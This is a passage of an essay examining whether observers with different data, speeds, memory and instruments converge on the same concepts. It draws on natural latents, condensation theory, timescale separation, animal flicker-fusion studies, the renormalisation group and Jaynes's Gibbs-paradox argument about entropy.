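Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, but their proof works for any division that Alice and Bob share. A small example shows what can happen if they don't share one.

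A device in a hallway records whether the light is on (a) and whether the door is open (b). A minute later it records both again. Nothing has changed, so the log is a, b, a, b. Assume a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no.

An observer who divides the log by time gets the parts (a, b) and (a, b). Either part reveals the state of both the light and the door, and that state determines both parts, so the natural latent is the pair (a, b), which has 2 bits. An observer who divides the same log by instrument gets (a, a) and (b, b). These parts are independent, so the only natural latent is an empty one.

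If an observer treats each of the four readings as a separate part, there is no natural latent. A latent variable that the observer could work out equally well from a reading of the light or a reading of the door would have to be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the two readings of the light agree.

All three observers have the same data and make the same predictions, and any of them could easily explain to the others what "the light is on" means. As with the choice of variables, the example is a bigger problem for the guarantee than for translation itself.

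### Latent variables that explain everything shared

The theorem also applies only if Bob explains all of the agreement between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell say one would typically aim for this when building a model. That is true of a scientist, but less true of an animal or a machine with a narrow job.

Suppose each object on a conveyor belt is either a ball or a box, and either red or green, with all four combinations equally likely. A colour camera photographs each object from two sides. Alice's natural latent is shape and colour together, which has 2 bits. Bob only has to sort the balls from the boxes, so he keeps only the shape. That leaves 1 bit of agreement between the photographs unexplained, so by the formula above Bob's latent variable may leave up to 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's. It leaves exactly 1 bit, the colour. Bob has seen the same photographs as Alice and could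 predict them equally well, so the difference comes entirely from what he wants to know.

### Observers with different data

If Bob instead has a black-and-white camera, red and green look alike in his pictures. His natural latent is again the shape, which carries 1 bit, but this time he has no record of the colour to go back to. Translation therefore works in only one direction, because Alice can work out Bob's concept by ignoring colour, but Bob can't work out hers.

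The theorem explains why Alice's concept determines Bob's. Alice can convert her photographs to black and white, so she and Bob can make the same predictions about the converted pictures. Shape is a natural latent of those pictures, and Alice's richer latent variable satisfies mediation for them, so it must determine the shape. The same argument doesn't work in reverse, because Bob makes no predictions about colour photographs.

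If Bob's camera records shape and ultraviolet brightness instead, both observers can produce the shape-only pictures, so shape translates in both directions. But if ultraviolet brightness is independent of colour, each observer has 1 bit that the other can't express.

The result depends heavily on that independence. If the factory's red paint always reflects ultraviolet and its green paint never does, Bob's 2 bits are the same as Alice's, even though their cameras detect different wavelengths. If the paints follow this rule 90 percent of the time, Bob's latent variable leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's instead of 1 bit. Different senses therefore produce different concepts only to the extent that the things they detect vary independently.

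For observers with different data, then, the guarantee covers only the observables that both can predict. The theorem leaves open whether a translation exists for the rest. It also assumes that the data is fixed, so it can't be used to determine whether Bob would learn about colour if he bought a better camera.

### When there is no natural latent

Another difficulty with the 90 percent case is that colour and ultraviolet brightness, treated as the two parts, share no exact natural latent.

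*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) uses two older ideas from information theory to explain what observers must share. In 1973, Gács and Körner measured what two observers share by the most information that both can calculate with certainty, each from their own data. In 1975, Wyner measured it by the simplest variable that explains all the dependence between their data. An exact natural latent must be calculable with certainty from either observer's data and must also explain all the dependence between the two, so it exists only when the two measures are equal.

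For two fair bits that match 90 percent of the time, the measures differ widely. Either colour can occur with either ultraviolet brightness, so there is nothing that both people can calculate with certainty, and the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits. The mutual information is 0.53 bits, but the simplest full explanation takes 0.87 bits. Even much less noise reduces the Gács–Körner measure to zero. If one person's copy of a shared bit has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a random bit, the measure falls from 1 bit to 0, although the mutual information is still about 0.95 bits.

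Exact natural latents are therefore very rare, and what matters is how good an approximate one can be. The next post in the same series, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), answers this for two people who watch a room through cameras in opposite corners. Suppose that each camera's signal is normally distributed and the correlation between them is ρ. The post calls the part of a concept that Alice could learn only by also seeing Bob's feed the remainder. If the concept has to explain all the agreement between the feeds, at least one of the two people is left with a remainder of

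½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits or more

At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.46 bits. It approaches half a bit as the feeds become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical.

It helps to let a shared concept leave some of the agreement between the feeds unexplained. At a correlation of 0.9, the feeds share 1.2 bits, and the best compromise leaves 0.18 bits unexplained and a remainder of 0.18 bits on each side. At 0.999, they share about 4.5 bits, and the error in the best compromise rises only to 0.21 bits. But at 0.5 they share 0.21 bits, and a full explanation would leave a remainder of 0.29 bits on each side, more than they share. Observers whose data overlap a great deal can therefore share rich concepts with little error, while those with only moderate overlap may have no shared concept worth using.

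According to the post, two observers with different views "never hold exactly the same concept". This is correct, but it makes the difference sound larger than it is. Suppose that Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's would double her sample and give her half a bit of information about the bias, however many rolls she already has. That would reduce her typical error by a factor of only about 1.4. Alice and Bob both have the concept of the die's bias, and pooling their data would just give them a more precise value for it.

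These remainders use the looser form of redundancy. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) offered a proof that wherever a natural latent exists in this looser sense, one also exists in the strict sense, at least approximately. An invalid step in that proof left the gap that Harwood and Gillen reported, but a new proof followed in August 2026. Like the original theorem, the new proof takes the variables and their probabilities as given.

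### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers some systems for which natural latents fail. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to carry as little text as possible. If two questions need the same background, writing it once in a notebook with both tags saves the clerk from carrying it twice when a visitor asks both.

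In the mathematical version, the questions are "given variables" and the notebooks are latent variables. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk carries no more text than the joint entropy of the answers, which is the theoretical minimum. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same given variables approximately correspond.

The hallway log has a perfect condensation even when each reading is a separate part. One notebook records the light and has tags for the first and third readings, while another records the door and has tags for the second and fourth. A question about the light takes 1 bit to answer, and a question about both takes 2. In *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026), Gillen and Chiang showed that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result, in which a single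 notebook holds everything the answers share.

Perfect condensations don't always exist either. Suppose the questions on the list are whether the light is on, whether the door is open, and whether those two answers are the same. Any two answers determine the third, so the three together contain only 2 bits. But no two answers share any information that could go in a shared notebook. A clerk who carries 1 bit for each single question must therefore carry 3 bits for all three.

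The theory also requires both observers to start from the same list of given variables. Demski prefers to think of these variables as questions of interest, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. If a perfect condensation exists, how often visitors ask each question doesn't matter. Interests then matter only by determining which questions are on the list, a much narrower role than critics such as Harwood give them. In *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), Demski suggests the readings of scientific instruments as a list on which different minds might agree.

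According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain agreement between observers without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But once the list is fixed, the mathematics gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables, much as in Wentworth's theory.

Other recent work assumes different common ground. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, tries to explain why a one-line dictionary entry can teach an English speaker the Chinese word for "horse", while someone who has never seen a horse needs a long description. In Hu's theory, a small hint can convey a concept if the two agents have overlapping experience and use the same procedure to reconstruct the concept from the hint. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that a learner can recover hidden concepts without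 assuming what kind of concepts they are, but the data must come in classes that differ from one another in enough ways.

Even with a shared list, two observers' concepts may not match one to one. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, where a position moves up or down by one at each step. One observer records the position halfway through the walk, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another starts by recording it a third of the way through. Both schemes satisfy the independence condition exactly, because where the walk goes next depends only on where it is now. Yet no record in one scheme need match a record in the other, though each can be estimated well from a few of the other scheme's records taken together.

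This is a difficulty for Wentworth's claim that good abstractions form a discrete set, because the first cut could move along the walk one step at a time, producing a long series of summaries that each differ only slightly from the last. A random walk is unusually featureless, though, and everyday objects may offer fewer choices of where to cut.

Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match when latent variables belong to clearly separate scales. If a tree is much larger than any of its branches, an observer can judge its position and rough shape from scattered points without examining any particular branch. If a branch makes up much of the tree, the observer can't describe either the tree or the branch properly without information about the other, and different observers may divide that information differently.

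## Size, speed and computing power

Eisenstat's trees and branches are easy to tell apart because they differ so much in size. Many of the theorems about natural abstractions leave out size and speed because they describe the limit of infinite distance or infinite time.

Real observers work at finite distances. An observer who kept only what survives the infinite limit of the telephone theorem would have no concept of a turning gear, or of nearly anything else people have a word for, because no trace of these things will remain at the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy is left. In their review, Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether each level gradually blends into the next. Wentworth agreed that finite distances were the right setting, and later wrote that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

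The 2025 theorem by Wentworth and Lorell does not require an infinite limit, but an observer must still choose which two parts of the world to compare, including how far apart they are in space or time. Observers of different sizes and speeds will choose differently.

### Two bits that flip at different rates

Wentworth and Lorell briefly describe a case they call timescale separation, in which a system changes at random, one step at a time. After T steps, one component of its state has almost certainly stayed the same, while the rest no longer carries any information about its starting value. The unchanged component should then be an approximate natural latent between the starting state and the state T steps later.

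A system of just two bits is enough to show how the answer depends on T. At each step, bit F (for fast) flips with probability 0.01 and bit S (for slow) flips with probability 0.00001. If a bit flips with probability p at each step, the chance that it differs from its starting value after n steps is

½ (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

The formula allows for pairs of flips that cancel out. From it one can calculate how much information the two states share about each bit:

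| Steps apart | Information shared about F (bits) | Information shared about S (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Between states one step apart, the natural latent is F and S together. Someone who sees only one of the states has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about F in the other, and almost none about S. Between states 1,000 steps apart, F in one state gives almost no information about F in the other, so the natural latent is S alone, again with an error of about 0.08 bits. Between states a million steps apart, the same is true of both bits, so the only natural latent is empty.

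The abstractions an observer should use therefore depend on its speed. A creature that plans one step ahead should track both bits, while one that plans 1,000 steps ahead should track only S. But the creatures' speeds don't affect how long each bit lasts. Both creatures would agree on every number in the table, since each is a fact about the process at a given interval.

Two observers also don't need exactly the same speed to agree. At any interval from about 200 to 1,000 steps, F is useless and S is nearly perfect. This range exists because F flips 1,000 times as often as S. Suppose a system instead had 100 bits covering the same range of rates, each flipping about 7 percent less often than the one before. An observer who planned 7 percent further ahead would keep roughly one bit fewer, and no range of intervals would give a stable answer. Wentworth could fairly reply that each bit is still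 a separate abstraction and that the observers are only using different subsets, but there would be no natural place to divide one level of description from the next.

Whether real systems have gaps between fast and slow changes is an empirical question that chemists often face when they simulate large molecules. A large molecule jiggles constantly but only occasionally changes from one stable shape to another. Researchers want to reduce the simulation to a short list of shapes and the rates of switching between them. Wang and Tiwary (2020), in *State Predictive Information Bottleneck*, trained a neural network to predict which of these stable states a system would be in after a chosen delay. On their benchmark systems, the delay controlled how coarse the list of states was.

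A case in *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (2013) suggests that the change can be sudden. A simulation followed a molecule with three stable shapes, A, B and C, for one millisecond. The molecule switched between A and B on a timescale of about 20 microseconds, and between B and C on one of about 40 microseconds. The researchers then fitted a model with only two states, which could represent just one of these processes. The model represented the faster process when it predicted over very short intervals, but switched abruptly to the slower one at an interval of about 0.3 microseconds.

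The jump is weak evidence that good summaries form a discrete set. We would expect a jump if they did, but a two-state model allows little compromise between summaries anyway, and the molecule entered and left shape C only once in the whole simulation. The jump also came long before the faster process could finish, so it can't be an example of the fading in the table.

A physicist who commented on Chan, Lang and Jenner's review suggested testing whether a coarse description suits a given scale by checking whether the current values of its variables are enough to predict their later values. For example, the density, temperature and flow of a fluid can be used to forecast the same three quantities a little later, without information about individual molecules. Most other sets of variables fail this test because their later values depend on details they leave out.

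The molecular models pass the test only at some time intervals. *Markov state models revisited* (2026) explains that when researchers group a molecule's detailed states into clusters, short-term predictions still depend on where in the cluster the molecule started. The starting point matters less over longer intervals, but the model then misses fast events. There may be no single interval that suits every cluster. So even for one molecule, an observer with a fixed speed might have good concepts for some of its behaviour and poor ones for the rest.

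### Fast observers and slow ones

A fast observer can understand a slow observer's concepts, but not the other way round, as with the colour camera and the black-and-white one. Someone who records the two bits at every step can work out what a slower observer would see, either by keeping one reading in every 1,000 or by averaging them. The slow observer can't work out what the fast one saw, because readings of F taken 1,000 steps apart look the same whether F flips with probability 0.01, flips with probability 0.02, or is set by a new coin toss for each reading.

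A fast observer also needs a long record to work out a slow observer's concepts. One that reads the bits at every step but lasts only 1,000 steps has about a 1 percent chance of seeing S flip, so it would probably mistake S for a fixed feature of the world.

Looking quickly also has drawbacks. According to *The speed of sight*, a study of how people differ in their speed of vision, slower vision may be better in dim light and for judging where a slow object is heading. An eye that gathers light for longer collects more of it for each reading. If every reading adds a random error of the same size, the sum of ten short readings has about three times the error of one long reading. So unless its individual readings are good, a fast observer cannot see everything a slow one does by averaging them.

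Animals differ a great deal in how fast they see. Biologists usually measure this by critical flicker fusion, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), which describes a study of 237 species, gives a rate of about 60 flashes a second for people and over 200 for some insects and birds. At the other extreme, the systematic review *A flashing light may not be that flashy* reports 0.57 flashes a second for a snail. The review's highest figure, 300 to 500 flashes a second for a beetle, is doubtful because it comes from a heat-sensing organ instead of an eye, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that it wasn't accurate.

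An animal's size is part of the explanation. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, gathered figures for 34 vertebrates, including 14 flashes a second for an eel, 45 for a great horned owl and 80 for a dog. Their statistical model accounted for evolutionary relationships, since closely related species tend to be alike. In the model, an extra 10 kilograms of body mass lowered the figure by about 2 flashes a second, while a tenfold higher metabolic rate per gram raised it by about 13. Living in dim light lowered it by about 41, roughly the same effect as an extra 200 kilograms.

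Healy and colleagues offer a physical reason for the effect of size. A heavy animal can't turn or stop quickly, so it gains little from information that is useful for only a few thousandths of a second. Fast vision also takes a lot of energy, so evolution should favour it only in animals that can use it. The later study of 237 species supports the general idea but suggests that way of life matters more than size. Flying animals had vision about twice as fast as that of other animals, and predators that chase fast prey had faster vision than animals that eat slow or stationary food. Among animals that live in water, smaller ones are more manoeuvrable and tended to have faster vision.

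These comparisons are rough. *Temporal vision*, a review of the field, reports that many measurements lack adequate records of light level and temperature, and finds only "some support" for the link with size and metabolism. Even for people, *Critical flicker fusion frequency* cites one range of about 10 to 60 flashes a second and another of 50 to 90, probably because researchers used different equipment and methods. But measurement problems of this size can't explain the difference between a snail and a fly.

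The effect of these differences on concepts is less clear. Healy and colleagues imagine a ground squirrel dodging a short-eared owl. Another squirrel may follow every turn, while the owl sees a smoother path because the finest movements happen too quickly for it. Both observers would presumably still track the fleeing squirrel's position and rough direction. That would fit Wentworth's view that limited minds use different subsets of the same abstractions, but none of these studies tested what concepts the animals have.

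Flicker fusion also covers only one part of how an animal handles time. Singhal, Birch and Seth have proposed a broader way of comparing species that also considers how an animal combines many inputs into a single moment and how often it revises the result (LSE, *New paper explores how animals experience time*, 2026). Those differences might affect an animal's concepts more than the speed of its eyes does.

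### Whether concepts carry over between scales

A slow observer of the two-bit system misses only some detail, but Stakenborg argues that differences of scale in physics go deeper. On this view, physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own range of scales and its own kinds of object. Textbooks often present one theory as the limit of another. General relativity becomes Newton's theory of gravity when speeds are low and gravity is weak, and the wave theory of light becomes the ray theory when the wavelength shrinks to zero. Stakenborg objects that many of these limits are singular, meaning that what happens close to the limit differs in kind from what happens at the limit itself.

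Sunlight makes bright, wavering lines, called caustics, on the floor of a swimming pool. They form where many rays of light come together, and ray theory predicts that they are infinitely bright. In reality, light waves interfere and make fine fringes around each line. The fringes get finer as the wavelength shrinks, but they remain at any wavelength above zero. Physicists need ray theory to locate the bright lines and wave theory to describe the fringes.

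Stakenborg infers that concepts learned at one scale need not carry over to another. A system that had learned to think of light as rays would need new concepts to reach the wave theory, because it could not get there by gradually refining its idea of a ray. Similarly, an AI that learned from data at several scales might end up with several sets of concepts that don't fit together, even with plenty of data from each scale.

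This is a good argument against the idea that one set of concepts works at every scale. It is weaker against convergence, because any observer who examines light closely enough will find the fringes, and physicists have learned both theories. The argument gives a reason to expect observers at different scales to start with different concepts, but no reason to expect observers at the same scale to disagree.

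The renormalisation group is a harder test for the argument. It is the standard method in physics for deriving a large-scale description of a system from a small-scale one. The physicist groups neighbouring parts into blocks, describes each block by one or a few numbers, rescales the result so that the blocks take the place of the original parts, and repeats. With each round, most of the original details matter less, while a few features, which physicists call "relevant", matter more.

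Coins and dice provide a toy version:

1. Toss a coin many times, scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails.
2. Add the scores in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps their typical spread the same.
3. Pair up the results and do it again, as many times as you like.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with a die, after adjusting its scores to have the same average and spread as the coin's.

At first, the two sets of scores look very different. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. It starts at −2 for the coin and about −1.27 for the die, and halves in every round. After ten rounds, each result combines 1,024 tosses or rolls, and the figures are −0.002 and −0.001. From these results alone, it would be very hard to tell which came from coins and which from dice.

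Near certain phase transitions, materials made of completely different particles have the same large-scale statistics, which physicists call universality. An observer at that scale can therefore have the right concepts without knowing what the material is made of. Universality also makes it hard to work backwards from the large scale to the small one, because many small-scale systems lead to the same large-scale description.

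Stakenborg replies to this objection that the renormalisation group itself depends on choices. Somebody must decide how to form the blocks, which details to remove and where to stop. The result is the same for many different materials, but not for every procedure. With the coins and dice, for example, if we divide each sum by 2 instead of √2, the results converge on a single number, the average, and there is no bell curve. An engineer designing a flood wall might keep the larger number in each pair instead of adding them, because what matters is the highest water level in a century, and that procedure gives yet another summary.

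This reply is correct, but the choice may be narrower than it sounds. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) connects the renormalisation group with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping as much information as possible about some other quantity. The paper proves that, for systems described by a field theory, when this other quantity is the state of distant parts of the system, the compression keeps the same features that the renormalisation group classifies as relevant. A physicist therefore need not decide in advance which features of a block to keep. The result supports Wentworth, whose definition of abstraction as information at a distance is very close to this one.

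*Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) explains that most versions of the renormalisation group require someone to rank the details of a system in advance, for example from fine to coarse. The information bottleneck works without this ranking, but someone must still specify what the summary should carry information about. Two observers who both want to predict distant parts of the system should get the same summary. An engineer designing a flood wall wants something else, and has no reason to use it.

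### Memory and computing power

An observer with enough memory and computing power might not need to summarise anything. Harwood illustrates this in *Abstractions are not Natural* with a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. The player moves a cursor from square to square and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million moves, the player gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half.

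A short program can play this game perfectly with four rules. In the top half, for instance, it flips a white square and leaves a black one alone. A longer program can play equally well without any concept of a top or bottom half, because it has two rules for each of the 36 squares, 72 in all. Harwood calls this a lookup table. If one training process penalises long programs and another doesn't, the first may produce the short program and the second the long one. The two systems would then have different abstractions despite sharing the same senses, world and goal.

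Even the long program uses some abstraction. Each rule depends only on the cursor's position and the colour of the square beneath it, and ignores the colours of the other 35 squares. A table that included the colour of every square would need an entry for each cursor position in each possible pattern of colours, or 36 × 2³⁶ (about 2.5 trillion) entries.

In his reply to Harwood, Wentworth agrees that a system could in principle model the world without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the level of quantum mechanics. But it would need exponentially more computing power, exponentially more data, or both. A system can also save resources by using abstractions that don't match the world, but then its predictions will be wrong. Wentworth claims that reasoning both efficiently and correctly requires natural abstractions, though different systems may use different ones.

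If the computing resources needed really do grow exponentially, having far more of them makes surprisingly little difference. With 1,000 times as much memory, the complete table could cover a grid of 45 squares instead of 36. A grid of 100 squares would need about 10³² entries.

The box of gas is an even clearer case because small errors in a molecule's path grow quickly. In ordinary air, each collision multiplies them by roughly 200. An observer who knew the position and velocity of every molecule to 100 decimal places, which quantum mechanics forbids, could follow individual molecules through about 40 collisions, or around six billionths of a second. Doubling the number of decimal places would add only another six billionths. So even an observer with an enormous memory needs the pressure and temperature to predict whether a tank will hold for the next minute, just as the engineer does.

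Harwood's example still survives this reply, because the abstraction in it saves so little. The concepts of a top half and a bottom half reduce 72 rules to four, a factor of 18, and a system with a slightly larger memory can easily do without them. Ignoring the other 35 squares saves a factor of tens of billions, and both of Harwood's programs do that. A system with more computing resources should therefore be able to do without abstractions that are merely convenient, but not those that make a problem manageable at all. It is unclear which group most everyday concepts belong to. A mind that could remember every tree it had seen might need the word "tree" less, but it would still have to deal with trees it hadn't seen.

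More computing power weakens only one of the two pressures that Wentworth and Lorell expect to push minds towards natural latents. A bigger system can pass more information between stages of its reasoning, so it has less need for the smallest adequate summary. The other pressure comes from the unreliability of individual inputs, which more memory doesn't reduce.

Some informal evidence suggests that a large memory can stop a system from learning general concepts. One commenter on Stakenborg's essay described training a network to learn which things often occur close together in a dataset. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, the network reached 97 percent accuracy on it, but nothing it had learned carried over to new data. When the dataset was too large to memorise, the same kind of network reached only about 43 percent accuracy, but it could sort novels it had never seen into coherent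 groups.

This is one person's brief account of their own experiments, but it fits Wentworth's argument about computing resources. Memorising works in Harwood's game because the table covers every situation that can arise, but it fails on an unfamiliar novel. How much a system needs abstractions depends on how much it can remember compared with the variety of what it has to handle, so a very large system with a narrow, repetitive job might need few of the abstractions that people use.

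## Senses and instruments

An observer can only summarise what its senses and instruments detect, however much memory it has. Soto and Wentworth's conversation about the box of gas began as an argument about goals but came to depend on this point.

### The argument about the gas

Soto's opening claim was that someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for pressure.

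Wentworth disagreed, arguing that pressure, volume and temperature are still an adequate summary for someone who cares only about one molecule's later position, because that position is part of the later state of the gas. He allowed an exception for someone who wants to know only the tenth binary digit of the position. That person needs no summary, because no measurement will improve on a guess.

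Soto did not accept this. A pressure reading narrows the gas down to one group of microstates, while a molecule's position narrows it down to a different group. The molecule is as likely to be in the left half of the box at high pressure as at low pressure, so tracking the pressure won't help find it.

In his next reply, Wentworth turned from what the observer wants to what it can detect. He said that observers start from observations of limited precision and can only decide how much of that information to throw away, so they don't get to choose which macrostates to track. Because of chaos, predicting the molecule's later position better than the three numbers allow would require extremely precise measurements of the molecules now.

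Soto and Wentworth were both right, because a summary can be adequate without being useful. Pressure and temperature don't help predict where in the box the molecule will be, so the smallest adequate summary for that purpose is the box itself. An observer who wanted to predict the molecule's later speed would also need the temperature. In both cases, an observer interested in one molecule keeps part of the usual summary rather than finding an unusual alternative.

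Wentworth's argument requires the observer to be unable to pick out a single molecule. Someone who could mark and watch one molecule would know its rough position without calculating its exact path. Collisions keep turning molecules around, so after a second in still air, a molecule typically ends up only about a centimetre from where it started. In a one-litre cube, it takes a few minutes to become equally likely to be anywhere. Until then, its rough position is useful information that pressure, volume and temperature don't include.

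Soto then arrived at the version based on the senses, and Wentworth accepted it, conceding that natural abstractions can depend on an observer's senses. Under the statement he accepted, they might also depend on goals if an abstraction is defined as a summary for a particular purpose. He did not concede that an observer can track any grouping of microstates it likes, or that different senses will permanently prevent capable observers from converging on the same abstractions.

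### Two kinds of argon

Physicists have had a similar argument for more than a century, usually about entropy. In thermodynamics, the entropy of a macrostate depends on how many microstates it contains:

S = k log W

Here W is the number of microstates, or more exactly the volume they fill in the space of all possible microstates, and k is a constant. Entropy therefore depends on how someone has grouped the microstates. Jaynes (1992) concluded in *The Gibbs Paradox* that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same gas, with every atom in the same place, without either being wrong.

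Jaynes took up a puzzle that J. Willard Gibbs had discussed in the 1870s. A partition divides a box into equal halves, with gas at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. If the gases are different, removing the partition lets them mix and the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. The rise is the same however similar the two gases are, but there is no rise if both sides contain the same gas.

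To explain the jump, Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 dissolves in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. Today's physicists can't separate the two kinds or tell that there are two. They assume that mixing argon with argon leaves the entropy unchanged, and all their measurements agree with this assumption.

After the discovery of Whifnium, an engineer can do something new:

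1. Put pure A1 in the left half of the box and pure A2 in the right half, with a Whifnium piston beside the partition. Then remove the partition.
2. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides. A1 can't pass through, so it pushes on the piston.
3. Let the piston move slowly, while heat flows in from outside to keep the temperature constant. As A1 expands to fill the box, it does ½nRT ln 2 of work.
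4. Add a second piston made of "Whafnium", which lets through A1 but not A2. It moves the other way and provides the same amount of work again.

The total work is nRT ln 2, which is the temperature multiplied by the rise in entropy. For one mole of argon (about 40 grams) at 300 kelvin, this is about 1,700 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person two and a half metres. Someone who treats argon as a single gas gets no work from it.

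To anyone who hasn't heard of Whifnium, the engineer's machine appears to break the second law of thermodynamics, because heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work while the argon has the same temperature, pressure and energy as before. The engineer sees no violation, because the two kinds of argon were separate and are now mixed. But a third person who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could build a machine that appeared to the engineer to break the law in the same way. Jaynes thought this could go on forever, because a physical system always has more large-scale properties than anybody observes or controls.

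The example is a strong argument that a good summary depends on an observer's instruments. Pressure, volume and temperature are enough for one experimenter but not for another. However, the new quantity (the share of the argon that is A1) supplements the old ones and doesn't replace them. As Jaynes pointed out, people who know about Whifnium can still ignore it, and their predictions will be correct for any experiment that doesn't use it.

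Wentworth could also reply that the share of A1 was a natural abstraction before anyone could measure it. The number of atoms of each kind doesn't change, and once the gases have mixed, any speck of the argon contains the two kinds in nearly the same proportions. This is a good reply, but it implies that, if Jaynes is right, the box of gas may have any number of good summaries, even though it is the standard example of a system with very few.

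### Groupings that predict their own future

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, reject the idea that entropy is purely a measure of ignorance. Taken literally, it would mean that "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". This is a little unfair to Jaynes, who thought that knowledge affects how much work someone can get out of a system, not what the system does when left alone. But Shalizi and Moore are right to ask for an account of what does not depend on the observer.

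Their own account gives the observer the first step and leaves the rest to physics:

1. The observer chooses what to measure.
2. The observer keeps a record of the measurements.
3. Any two records that give the same probabilities for all future measurements count as the same state.

Someone who knows the current state can predict future measurements and the next state as well as someone who has the whole record. Shalizi and Moore cite a proof that no coarser grouping of the records predicts equally well, and that any finer one only adds distinctions that don't change the predictions.

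For example, an observer who records only the position of an object moving at a constant velocity can't predict its next position from the latest reading, but can from the last two. Records that end at the same position therefore belong to different states if the object was moving at different velocities. To make the prediction, an observer who had never thought of velocity would have to invent it or something equivalent.

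Sometimes the procedure removes distinctions instead. The rod-shaped molecules in one kind of liquid crystal are the same at both ends, so an observer who recorded whether they pointed left or right would find that the direction was random and predicted nothing.

For an ideal gas near equilibrium, pressure, volume and temperature already predict their own future, so the procedure leaves them unchanged. Shalizi and Moore also compare how efficiently different descriptions predict their own future, using a measure that does not depend on what anyone wants to know about the gas. In a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, the total energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87 percent) help predict its value a millisecond later. Specifying the full microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which only half help predict the microstate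 a billionth of a second later.

Even so, they don't think physics determines what an observer should start by measuring. Different starting measurements generally lead to different states, and one set of states isn't always a coarser version of the other. This is close to the position Soto reached. It also resembles the theory of condensation, in which the right latent variables are a matter of fact once the list of questions is fixed.

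### Is coarse-graining imposed from outside?

Stakenborg argues that somebody has to impose the coarse-graining, partly because of how microstates are counted. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists count microstates by dividing the possibilities into small cells of arbitrary size. Stakenborg infers that entropy is not uniquely defined.

The entropy of a macrostate depends on the size of the cells used to count its microstates, but this has little effect on anything measurable. If the number of molecules is fixed, halving the cell size doubles the count for every macrostate. The ratio between the counts of any two macrostates stays the same, and so does the difference between their entropies. The work in Jaynes's example depends only on that difference.

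The choice of macrostates matters far more, and here Stakenborg is partly right. An experimenter would find no reason in the equations for argon atoms to keep track of two kinds of argon. But Shalizi and Moore's procedure shows that an observer can't make a grouping useful just by choosing it. If someone measures the average height of the molecules whose speed begins with a 7, the result will always be about half the height of the box, and a record of its tiny variations will be almost no help in predicting the next one. The procedure shows that this is a poor choice, though it doesn't lead the observer to measure temperature instead.

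Stakenborg also points out that the entropy of an exact description never changes, and only the entropy of a coarse-grained description grows. Jaynes would have agreed, since he thought the second law holds only for a chosen set of variables. But observers who use different descriptions of an ice cube will still see it melt at the same time.

The thermometer is a better test of how much an observer contributes. *How macrostates come about?*, by Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, builds on work by Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker, who argue that an instrument groups microstates through its physical interaction with a system. Each mercury level corresponds to a set of microstates of the gas. A pressure gauge groups the same microstates differently, so macrostates are relative to an instrument. Yet the gas law relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas whether or not anyone measures them.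 Mercury just happens to respond to temperature, and in a world with the same gas law but no thermal expansion, a mercury thermometer would be useless.

In practice, the readings of a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree, though nothing guarantees in advance that the two will group the microstates of a gas in the same way. Gömöri and colleagues show that if one instrument tracks a system perfectly and a second always agrees with the first, both are tracking the same macrostates. They attribute the agreement to the temperature of the gas, which they regard as a property of the gas itself. This counts against the idea that observers simply impose temperature on the gas.

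Agreement between instruments is not enough, however, because at least one of them must also respond to the gas. The same paper describes a case in which two instruments always match but neither depends on the system.

Temperature is also useful for a wide range of systems. Stakenborg notes that a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have temperatures despite their different constituents, and takes this as evidence that temperature is a handy summary rather than a division that already exists in nature. It could just as well be evidence for Wentworth's view, since a summary that works for such different systems probably doesn't depend on one kind of observer. Shalizi and Moore admit that they can't explain why temperature works almost everywhere, and know of nobody who can.

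### What people know about things they cannot see

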